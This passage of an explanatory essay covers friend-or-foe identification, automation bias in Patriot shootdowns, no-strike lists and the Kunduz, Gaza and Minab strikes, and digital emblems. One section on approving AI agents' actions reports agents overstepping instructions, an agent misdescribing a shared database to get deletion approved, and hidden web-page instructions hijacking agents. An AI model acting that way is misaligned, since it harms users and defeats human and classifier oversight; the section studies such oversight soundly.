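extra delay ≥ 2*d* / *c*

If the friend is 30 kilometers away, the delay is at least 200 microseconds, so the reply seems to come from 30 kilometers beyond the aircraft that the radar is tracking. The enemy cannot make up the lost time, because no signal travels faster than light. But if the friend is only 150 meters away, the delay could be as little as one microsecond, which is much harder to notice. Newer car keys measure their distance from the car to within 10 centimeters, which requires timing a signal to less than a billionth of a second.

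Timing is therefore weakest against an enemy flying close to a friend. Suppose a fighter sends a question to an enemy bomber, and the bomber relays it to the fighter's wingman and repeats the answer. If the encrypted reply included the answering aircraft's name, the fighter would receive its wingman's name and recognize the trick, but Mode 4's four bits are too few for this. According to Anderson, Mark XII prevents such attacks by sending its questions in a narrow beam, which also makes relays harder.

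### Keys in the wrong hands

These defenses fail if the enemy has the key. A captured transponder with a current key can answer new questions correctly, without delay and from the right place. The enemy can keep using it this way until the key changes.

Equipment is harder to take back than keys. The Office of Technology Assessment considered what would happen if the United States shared IFF with temporary allies, as it might have wanted to with Syria in the 1991 Gulf War. Once the keys had changed, a former ally could not answer American questions, but it could load its own keys into the equipment and have a good IFF system for its forces. The study suggested that a simpler, compatible version for such allies might be ideal.

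The damage from a stolen key also depends on how many devices share it. Some parking garages give each subscriber's token a different key, so a thief who extracts one can copy only that token. But Volkswagen used the same master keys for millions of cars at a time. Similarly, if all of a force's aircraft share a key, an enemy who captures one transponder can pose as any friendly aircraft until the key is changed.

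Encryption cannot detect when a credential's rightful holder misuses it. In May 1943, a German crew defected to Scotland in a Ju 88 night fighter, and the British examined its radar. If German defenses had interrogated the aircraft on its way out, its transponder could have given a valid reply.

Attackers can also trick an honest key holder. Anderson describes a fraud in which a website asks visitors to prove their age by using their phones to sign a random-looking number. Signing it authorizes an order for gold coins that the website has just placed in the visitor's name. The signature is genuine, but the visitor does not know what it authorizes. Similarly, an AI agent's valid access token can show which agent sent a request, but not whether the agent was following its user's instructions or ones an attacker had hidden on a web page.

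### Public and secret signs

A military aircraft needs only its own side to recognize it, but a hospital or an aid convoy needs every armed force nearby to recognize it, including forces that might want to harm it. If everyone can read its sign, an attacker can use the sign to find it. If reading the sign requires a secret key, forces without the key may attack by mistake. The hospital would have to arrange keys with every side in the war, and any of them could leak or abuse the keys.

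Whether a public sign reduces attacks depends on who sees it. Let *h* be the share of armed observers who would attack the protected party deliberately if they found it. Let *m* be how much the sign lowers the chance that one of the others attacks by mistake, and *d* how much it raises the chance that a hostile observer finds the party and attacks. The sign reduces attacks overall only if:

(1 − *h*) × *m* > *h* × *d*, or *h* < *m* / (*m* + *d*)

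Suppose a sign on a moving convoy lowers the risk of a mistaken attack by 2 percentage points but raises the risk of a deliberate one by 50. The sign helps only if fewer than about 4 percent of observers are hostile. A large hospital's location is usually well known, so attackers learn little from a sign there, and it might raise the risk of a deliberate attack by only 2 points. With the same reduction in mistaken attacks, that sign helps as long as fewer than half of observers are hostile. These numbers are invented, but they show why a marking that suits a hospital might endanger a convoy.

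A digital signature can make a public sign hard to forge, because anyone can check the signature but only the holder of a private key can create it. If digital versions of the Red Cross emblem used such signatures, an attacker could not easily pose as a hospital, but could still use the emblem to find one.

Another approach is to answer only authorized questioners, as Mode 4 does. But the reply goes out in all directions, so an enemy may detect it even if they can't decipher it. The canceled Mark XV would have reduced this risk by spreading the signal over many frequencies and making the reply only as strong as the distance required.

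A protection allowlist for AI agents involves the same trade-off. If the list contains the addresses of domestic violence shelters, abusers could use a published copy to find them. The operator could keep the list secret and let agents ask only whether a particular address is protected, but an abuser's agent could then ask about every address in the city. If the operator accepts questions only from approved agents, an unapproved agent cannot find the shelters this way, but it also cannot learn which addresses to avoid.

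## Why operators defer to the machine's answer

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as a Patriot crew did when it fired at a Tornado that the system had labeled a missile. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The crew of the USS *Gettysburg* did this when it believed its IFF was working, saw no friendly label on two jets, and took them for missiles.

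Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing prompts an operator to check when an alarm fails to sound. A recommendation at least gives the operator something to question.

A crew can trust a machine without being biased. Whether it trusted the machine too much depends on how often the machine was right and what else the crew could have known.

### How the Patriot crews learned to trust the system

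US Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defense school, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why. He worried about what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". A team that included the engineering psychologist John Hawley read the official inquiries, interviewed people at the base and watched crews train.

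Hawley's 2007 study traces the problem to design decisions made decades before the war. Patriot's designers automated as much as they could and left operators the tasks the system could not handle. They gave little thought to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train operators for them. Hawley's team called this "undisciplined automation".

Two other problems made this worse. First, Patriot had misclassified targets in tests, but warnings about this were never included in the crews' training or tactics. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could. Second, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 had made the Army more confident in it, and crews learned a culture of "trusting the system without question".

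The crews' training did nothing to correct this. It consisted largely of drills, and the Army judged crews by how well they performed them, so a crew could qualify for combat without ever having to doubt a label. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. Its own board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

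In this chain, automation bias comes just before the shootdowns. Hawley argues that the operators mostly did what they were trained to do. If so, punishing them would change little, because the next crew would have the same training and screens.

The operators' job had also changed so gradually that nobody redesigned it. Early Patriot crews controlled engagements largely by hand. As upgrades added automation, crews came to watch the system and step in when it went wrong. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who is confused, distracted or slow in effect approves the shot.

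Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot used the same logic in much more crowded airspace.

Explanations written after an accident can make it look more predictable than it was. Hawley's explanation is more credible than most because he had warned the Army in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns. By his account, a senior specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley himself makes the more modest claim that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a system, but not when or how often.

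Two shootdowns are also too few to show how much each link in the chain contributed. A 2006 test of new Patriot software did not settle the question. The Army had written the software to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq, but mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still all too frequent in the test. Because the crews were again poorly trained, the mistakes could have come from the software, the training or both.

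Before the Army could release new equipment, the program's managers had to present a plan for correcting any hardware or software faults found in testing, but no one had to present a plan for correcting training. The official who evaluated the tests had no authority to demand one. According to Hawley, reviewers had dismissed many earlier problems with Patriot operators as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

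### What the operators could have added

Crews that fired at targets labeled as missiles were right in nine of 11 cases. By the formula used earlier for silent targets, firing on such a label does less harm on average than holding fire if:

harm from a missed missile / harm from shooting a friend > (2/11) / (9/11) = 2/9

Firing would be justified even if a missed missile did only about a fifth as much harm as the loss of a friendly aircraft. This estimate counts only the labels that led to an engagement, and crews may have disregarded other false ones. Still, trusting the label seems to have been a reasonable general policy. To do better, an operator would have needed information not already reflected in the label to tell the two false labels from the nine true ones.

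A person who sees only a machine's conclusion can accept or reject it but can't check it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little information for checking the machine's conclusion and little time to find more. The British inquiry put the time available at about a minute, while Hawley's 2007 study gives less than 10 seconds.

Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown disagree about whether anyone deferred to the machine. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization. According to that report, Patriot recommended firing and the operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If that account is right, the operator made a clear error of commission.

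In Hawley's account, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Like Postol, Hawley blames radar interference for the false track. He says that the interceptor's seeker, searching for a missile, found the F/A-18.

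The published accounts do not settle which version is right. Central Command's summary also describes an order to launch, which fits the Center for Naval Analyses' version better. Hawley's team had read the inquiry's documents, but *Patriot Wars* appeared 14 years after the event. If Hawley is right, the officer was wrong about what the machine would do next, not about whether to believe it. Even a very skeptical officer might have readied the launchers, since that seems like a harmless precaution. An on-screen warning that ready launchers would fire at once could have helped more than skepticism.

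The Army's board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board already knew the outcome.

The Army later changed how crews use Patriot, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control. According to Brookings, the Army's manual now requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually. Crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. Patriot had misclassified the two friendly aircraft as missiles of these types, so this rule alone would not have put either shot under manual control.

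Other changes apply whatever the label. As of 2017, the Air Force had to authorize any Patriot shot, and instructors taught crews how to question the system's classification. But Hawley wrote that the Army had not made training much longer and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Vane had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that any training can make people good at watching a machine for hours in case it makes a mistake.

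Hawley wants to keep automatic engagement. Operators who trusted the system too little and insisted on checking every target could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and the missiles that got through could kill people.

### Experiments with identification aids

Accident investigators have to infer how much an operator relied on a machine, but researchers can measure it in experiments. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes a laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001). College students looked at pictures of military terrain and decided, with the help of an automated detector, whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. The researchers varied how often the detector was right. The students over-relied on it more often than they under-relied on it, even when its reliability was very low, and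 they were not especially sensitive to how reliable it was.

A student who wrongly reports a soldier in a picture harms no one, so Kogler gave 12 military police soldiers live ammunition and pop-up targets on an outdoor range. Targets in standard American camouflage were friends, and those in a tiger-stripe pattern were enemies. They appeared 75 to 200 meters away, each for three or four seconds or until the soldier hit it. Every run had ten enemies and five friends. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and avoid shooting friends.

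The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, and the darkest were close to dusk. They fired without an identification aid, with a perfect one, and with one that recognized only 60 percent of friends. The aid imitated a rifle-mounted IFF. When the soldier pressed a switch, a voice in a headset said "friend" or "unknown". With the imperfect aid, the soldier heard "unknown" for two of the five friends and all ten enemies. Kogler told the soldiers before each run how reliable the aid would be.

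With the darkest goggles and no aid, the soldiers shot at an average of 3.4 of the five friends. With the perfect aid, they shot at none of the 180 friendly targets, whichever goggles they wore. Compared with no aid, the imperfect aid significantly reduced friendly fire only in the dimmest light. After each run, the soldiers reported relying more on the aid in the dimmest light and more on their own eyes in the brightest.

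Kogler concludes that soldiers who could barely see relied on the imperfect aid and shot friends that it labeled "unknown", and treats this as misuse of automation. But their decision was reasonable, because ten of the 12 targets labeled "unknown" in each run (83 percent) were enemies. A soldier who saw nothing and shot at every "unknown" would hit at most two friends per run, compared with the 3.4 that soldiers shot at without help.

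The same habit would be disastrous where friends are more common, as they were over Iraq. With ten enemies and 1,000 friends, the same aid would label 410 targets "unknown", of which only about 2 percent would be enemies. Even if soldiers know how reliable an aid is, they can't judge how likely an "unknown" target is to be an enemy unless they also know roughly how many friends are in the area.

The aid did not measurably slow soldiers down or make them miss more enemies. They missed about one in ten with or without it. Using the aid took 1.9 seconds on average, but soldiers fired after 3.3 seconds with it and 3.4 without it, apparently because they spent less time deciding. But the simulated aid was easy to use, nobody was shooting back, and there were no civilians on the range. If there had been, even an aid that identified every friend correctly would have labeled some people "unknown"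 whom the soldiers should not have shot.

People may fill that gap by assuming hostility, even when they are in no danger. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) summarizes a study in which about one in four Americans supported a military strike that would kill a civilian, but 53 percent supported it when the bystander was "unidentified". Participants were members of the public, not trained operators, and some increase makes sense because an unidentified person might be a combatant. But the researchers attributed the difference to people assuming that the person was an enemy.

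### When people disregard correct data

Some of the worst shootdowns would not have happened if operators had always deferred to their machines. The pilot who led the attack on the Black Hawks in 1994 received a brief friendly reply and dismissed it as an equipment fault. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* believed that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending, although the ship's computer showed it climbing.

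Expectations explain these cases better than automation bias does. The fighter pilots expected no friendly helicopters, and the *Vincennes* crew feared an attack. Both groups held to their beliefs even when some of the data contradicted them.

The Patriot cases don't show whether the crews trusted the machine or their own expectations. The crews expected missiles and their screens showed missiles, so either would have led to the same decision. Kogler's experiment comes closer to separating the two, because the soldiers in the darkest goggles had little evidence of their own and said they relied mostly on the aid. This fits earlier research Kogler cites, which found that people use automation when they are more confident in it than in their own abilities.

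People are likely to defer to a machine most when they have no other evidence and no firm belief. Those who are already convinced may accept its answer if it fits their belief and explain it away if it doesn't. Teaching every crew to be more skeptical of its computer could have helped in Kuwait, but it might have made the *Vincennes* crew even less likely to believe the correct altitude. A rule that someone must resolve any contradiction before firing would address both problems better, if there is time.

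### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before taking certain actions. That person is in much the same position as a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode, since the action doesn't happen until they approve it. An important difference is that most requests in ordinary software work are harmless and leave time to think.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code can run commands and change files on a user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people pay less attention as the requests pile up. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent.

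These rates exclude the actions that users had stopped reviewing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. So the share of actions that went ahead without a person objecting was probably higher than 97 percent.

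A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 99 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of all requests. The table compares two imaginary reviewers who each receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 95 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 205 of 9,900 | 286 of 9,900 |
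| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 5 | 86 |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, but the inattentive one lets through 17 times as many dangerous actions. People can reject harmless requests for many reasons, such as preferring a different way to do the task. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to give them requests known to be dangerous and count how many they reject.

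Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. An automated classifier that Anthropic uses to review the agent's actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

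The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers helped least with the commands that the classifier missed, rejecting only 5 percent of them, compared with about 15 percent of those it caught.

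The result probably understates how well people protect their own work. The testers had no real projects to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete months of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can safely run with fewer interruptions. But the result is far more informative than the approval rate, because the researchers knew which answer was right.

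Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This does not prove the classifier caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model, not a person.

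The classifier does not replace a reviewer who reads everything. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fewer requests and clearer ones

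Fewer requests would probably help, but not enough. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the decline, but it can't explain why the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands near the start. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that the agent would not propose anything harmful.

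Asking less often also means that some dangerous actions never reach a person. Suppose a filter chooses which requests to show, and that the shorter list raises the reviewer's catch rate from 5 to 17 percent. If the filter shows the reviewer a share *s* of the dangerous requests and lets the rest go ahead, the reviewer catches more of them overall only if:

*s* × 17% > 5%, or *s* > 29%

Even a mediocre filter could meet this standard. But a reviewer who was shown every dangerous request would still approve 83 percent of them. To stop many more of them, the filter has to block some actions itself, or the reviewer has to judge the remaining ones much more accurately.

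Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them altogether. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted the classifier because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks. A strict approval system may protect less than a looser one if people bypass it.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for whole tasks, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan comes before the work and describes it as a whole, so it may be easier to judge than a single command. But users may also reject a plan because it would build the wrong feature or take too long. The higher rejection rate shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

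*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that people used an automated aid more accurately when its advice was more transparent. It found no benefit from feedback meant to adjust how much people trusted the aid. The study did not test permission requests from coding agents, but its results suggest that showing what a command will delete might work better than reminding users to be careful.

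An agent that has misunderstood its task may describe a shared database as its own test copy, and a user who relies on that description will approve deleting it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When engineers included these explanations and the agent's tool outputs, the classifier did worse at catching actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. The same explanations could mislead a person, so an approval request should also show facts that software has checked independently, such as who owns the database and whether a backup exists.

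## People and places protected without a credential

Most of the people an armed force must not attack carry no transponder, key or sign. The law of war (international humanitarian law) protects them anyway, because of who they are and what they are doing.

### Civilian status and the rule of doubt

The main treaty on this subject is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I. Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion. As Every Casualty's *Victim status* summarizes it, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to a state's armed forces or an organized resistance movement and has not taken up arms to resist an invasion. Civilians don't have to register or wear an identifying mark. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

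In its casebook, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the rule as a limit on attackers, who may directly target only combatants, other fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. This is closer to an allowlist of targets than to a list of who is protected. An attacker needs evidence that a target belongs to one of the permitted classes, and the law protects everyone else by default.

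Some groups have additional protection, including medical staff, aid workers, peacekeepers and soldiers who have surrendered. A soldier can surrender in a second by raising both hands, which is faster than anyone could update a list of protected people.

The treaty also has a default rule for uncertain cases. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 sets a similar rule for buildings and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using one of them for military action must presume that the enemy is not.

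The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough, and some governments have narrowed the rule. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that Article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. France made a similar declaration. The United States never ratified the treaty. For years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contained such a rule. A 2023 revision reversed this position and told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

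The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* argues that customary law includes the presumption but that its precise scope is unclear. Most of the national practice that the ICRC has collected recognizes it, though the mildest versions only give people the benefit of the doubt. The customary rule matters here because US and Israeli forces carried out the three attacks described below, and neither country has ratified the treaty.

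Even the strictest version applies only when somebody has doubts, so it doesn't restrain an attacker who is confident but wrong.

### What the red cross emblem shows

The red cross has been an internationally recognized sign of protection since the first Geneva Convention in 1864. It shows that a hospital or ambulance is protected, but it does not create the protection. The treaty's annex on identification makes this explicit, and a 2005 protocol repeats that the duty to respect protected people and objects does not depend on the emblem.

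The laws of war protect a hospital even if it has no red cross on its roof. An ammunition depot remains a lawful target if someone paints a red cross on it, and painting the cross is itself illegal. A hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy, but the attacker must normally give a warning first and allow time to comply.

A missing emblem proves even less than a missing IFF reply. Friendly military aircraft are supposed to carry transponders, but most buildings, whether houses, schools or barracks, have no emblem.

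### How a no-strike list works

Because so few protected places are marked, armed forces also keep lists of them. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009; revised 2015) sets out the American rules. Analysts identify a place, work out what it is and nominate it for the list. Other staff verify the entry, approve it and send the list to the units that need it. The rules also cover what to do when a place changes status, for example because enemy troops have moved in.

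A no-strike list typically includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Staff build it separately from the target list, so a hospital can be listed before anyone has thought of attacking the building next door. When planners propose a target, they check it against the no-strike list and estimate the harm to anything protected nearby.

A list prevents a mistaken attack only if every step works. Let *e* be the chance that a protected place has a correct entry, *r* the chance that the entry reaches the people about to fire, and *c* the chance that someone compares it with the point where the weapon is actually aimed. If these are independent:

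P(the list stops the attack) = *e* × *r* × *c*

If each of the three steps works 95 percent of the time, the list stops 86 percent of mistaken attacks. If the comparison happens only half the time, the figure drops to 45 percent, and perfecting the other two steps would raise it only to 50 percent.

### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on October 3, 2015, an American AC-130, a transport plane converted to carry heavy guns, fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF) ran the hospital as a trauma center. The attack killed 42 people, 14 of them MSF staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016). According to the Pentagon's report, nobody had independently verified the total.

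The hospital was on the American no-strike list, and MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan officials again days before the strike. But the aircraft's crew did not have the list. They had taken off 69 minutes early to support troops on the ground, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), and PBS reports that nobody had loaded the data into the aircraft's systems. Someone emailed the data to the plane, but one of its main communications systems failed on the way to Kunduz.

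The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized, about 400 meters from the hospital. Early in the mission, a surface-to-air missile had driven the plane off its planned course, and from farther away its targeting system pointed to an open field instead of the building. The crew then searched nearby for a building that matched the description it had received by radio, and found the hospital.

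The crew's headquarters did have the list. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew had radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. Nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry.

According to CENTCOM's summary of the investigation, the first shots came at about 2:08 a.m. MSF began calling American officials at about 2:19, but with fighting all around the city, it was initially unclear who was attacking the hospital. The warning passed through several levels of command before the officer on the ground stopped the attack at about 2:38, some 19 minutes after MSF's first call.

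Afterward, American forces arranged for aircraft to carry no-strike lists (Bangor Daily News, 2016). A list on board would probably have helped in Kunduz, because the crew was able to report the correct coordinates of the building it was about to hit. But the software or crew would have had to check those coordinates against the list. Checking the building the crew believed it was attacking would have found no match, because that building was a lawful target.

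The published version of U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) leaves some questions open. Large parts are blacked out, and the approving commander rejected many of the investigators' general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause of the attack. The investigation did find that no gunfire had come from the hospital, according to The Intercept (2016), contradicting some Afghan officials' claims that the Taliban were fighting from there. The military disciplined 16 people and concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. MSF objected that the American military had investigated itself and called for an independent inquiry.

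### The World Central Kitchen convoy

Unlike a hospital, an aid convoy moves, so it has to arrange its protection again for every trip. In Gaza on the night of April 1, 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, one after another within about five minutes. The strikes killed seven aid workers. Some survivors of the first missile had moved to another car, which was then hit too.

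The charity had agreed its movements with the Israeli military in advance, the nearest equivalent to being on a no-strike list. The military's inquiry, published four days later, found that the details had not reached the team that attacked the cars. The charity's logo was on the cars' roofs, but according to the inquiry, the drone's camera could not pick it up in the dark. The American soldiers' infrared strobes in Afghanistan had failed in the same way, as genuine signals that the shooter's sensor could not detect.

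Better delivery of the plan might not have prevented the attack. The drone team had seen a gunman with the aid trucks that the cars were escorting, and came to believe that Hamas fighters had taken over the cars. One operator thought an aid worker's bag was a gun. A team that knows a convoy is on the list can still attack it if it believes different people are now inside. The team would have needed to check with the charity who was in the cars, or at least to resolve its doubt in the passengers' favor.

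The military dismissed two officers and said the attack had seriously violated its procedures. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the case for the Australian government because one of the dead was Australian. His August 2024 report found that the attack was not knowingly or deliberately directed at the charity, and that the convoy's armed local guards had contributed to the mistake. The charity's founder, José Andrés, had said that Israeli forces targeted the workers "systematically, car by car". The charity also said the military could not credibly investigate itself.

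### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182. A preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

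The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the American target database still classified it that way. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, relays these details from a Bloomberg investigation.

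An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays Los Angeles Times reporting, staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

No published account establishes whether the school was also on a no-strike list. If it was, two American records contradicted each other and nobody noticed. If it was not, which seems more likely given what the target database contained, checking the target against the list would have made the attack look safer than it was. The remedy adopted after Kunduz, loading the list onto the aircraft or missile, can protect only places on the list.

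The military did have reason to doubt its information. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report by Cohen based on unnamed sources, says that warnings in military databases showed the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings to save time. Under Article 52, a school should be spared when there is doubt about whether it has a military use. But someone who mistakes a school for a naval facility won't ask that question, and so can easily miss the protection. A warning that the record was old should have led someone to check what the building was.

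American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With that many targets, even a very accurate process is likely to make a terrible mistake. If each of 1,000 targets independently had a 0.1 percent chance of being a misidentified civilian building, the chance of at least one such error would be 63 percent. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught errors, but according to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site.

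How far AI contributed is disputed. The military used Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to draw up target lists in minutes instead of hours. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. It has since added a check for such inconsistencies.

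Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for missing the changes in the satellite images. It argues that AI might have prevented the attack, because even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest, because in both the original error was human: someone should have updated a record years before. Software then let staff act on that record faster, and some of them assumed the software was also checking it.

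The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than four months after the attack, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. President Trump has acknowledged that old intelligence may have played a part but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would hold back its nearly finished investigation until after the November elections. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the investigation.

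### An emblem for computer systems

Military hackers can also harm a hospital by disabling its computers, and someone attacking over the internet cannot see a red cross on the roof. The ICRC therefore began a project in 2020 to develop a digital emblem, which would mark the computers and networks of medical services and Red Cross organizations as protected under the law of war. It published its first full report on the project in 2022.

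Felix Linker and David Basin, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, proposed a design in *ADEM* (2023), short for "authentic digital emblem". It works roughly as follows:

1. The hospital writes a short statement listing the internet addresses that are protected, and signs it with its own private key.
2. An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement confirming that the key belongs to a hospital entitled to protection.
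3. The hospital publishes both through ordinary internet systems, such as DNS, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.
4. An attacker's software reads the emblem, checks the signatures and decides whether it trusts any of the endorsers.

Under ADEM, each protected organization issues its own emblem, and any number of authorities can endorse it. An attacker does not have to trust the enemy's government if a neutral country or an international organization has also endorsed a hospital's emblem. Signed endorsements also make authorities accountable, since an authority that endorses a military server leaves proof of it.

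Attackers might be unwilling to check for an emblem if checking would expose them. ADEM addresses this by sending or publishing the emblem so widely that reading it looks like normal traffic. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes an emblem that an attacker can verify without even the marked device learning of the check.

A valid ADEM emblem shows that the holder of a key claims protection for certain addresses and that named authorities support the claim, but not what the computers at those addresses are doing. A government could run a military operation through a hospital's network and use its emblem as cover. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* addresses this risk by assuming that either side in a conflict may cheat and tying the proof to a particular device, which generates it afresh each time. This makes an emblem harder to move to another machine, but a protected machine can still be misused.

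The technical format is not yet settled. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic standards, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. Governments would also have to decide how to give the emblem legal force, perhaps by amending the annex to Additional Protocol I or adopting a new protocol.

A digital emblem only informs attackers who choose to look for it; unlike a firewall, it does not block them. Self-spreading malware will spare a hospital only if its author programmed it to check for the emblem, and a criminal gang demanding ransom might use the emblem to find victims that cannot risk being offline. The ICRC's case for the emblem rests on attackers who want to obey the law, or at least avoid the consequences of breaking it. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* also argues that an emblem is needed even though some parties disregard the law. At present,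 even a careful military hacker may have no reliable way to tell that a server belongs to a hospital.

### Weapons that refuse to attack a protected sign

In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, Australian researchers in defense technology and military ethics, propose weapons that can recognize protected signs, such as a red cross or a gesture of surrender. People would still choose the targets, but the weapon would call off or divert an attack when it detected one of these signs.

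They contrast this with "maximally-just" AI, which would decide for itself whether an attack was ethical. Recognizing a few symbols is far easier. The weapon's sensors also get the last view of the target, so they might detect something that was absent or overlooked when a commander approved the attack.

The recognition step in Scholz and Galliott's design can stop a weapon from firing but can never cause it to fire. Most civilians have no sign for the weapon to recognize, but an unmarked family is in no more danger from it than from an ordinary missile aimed at the same spot.

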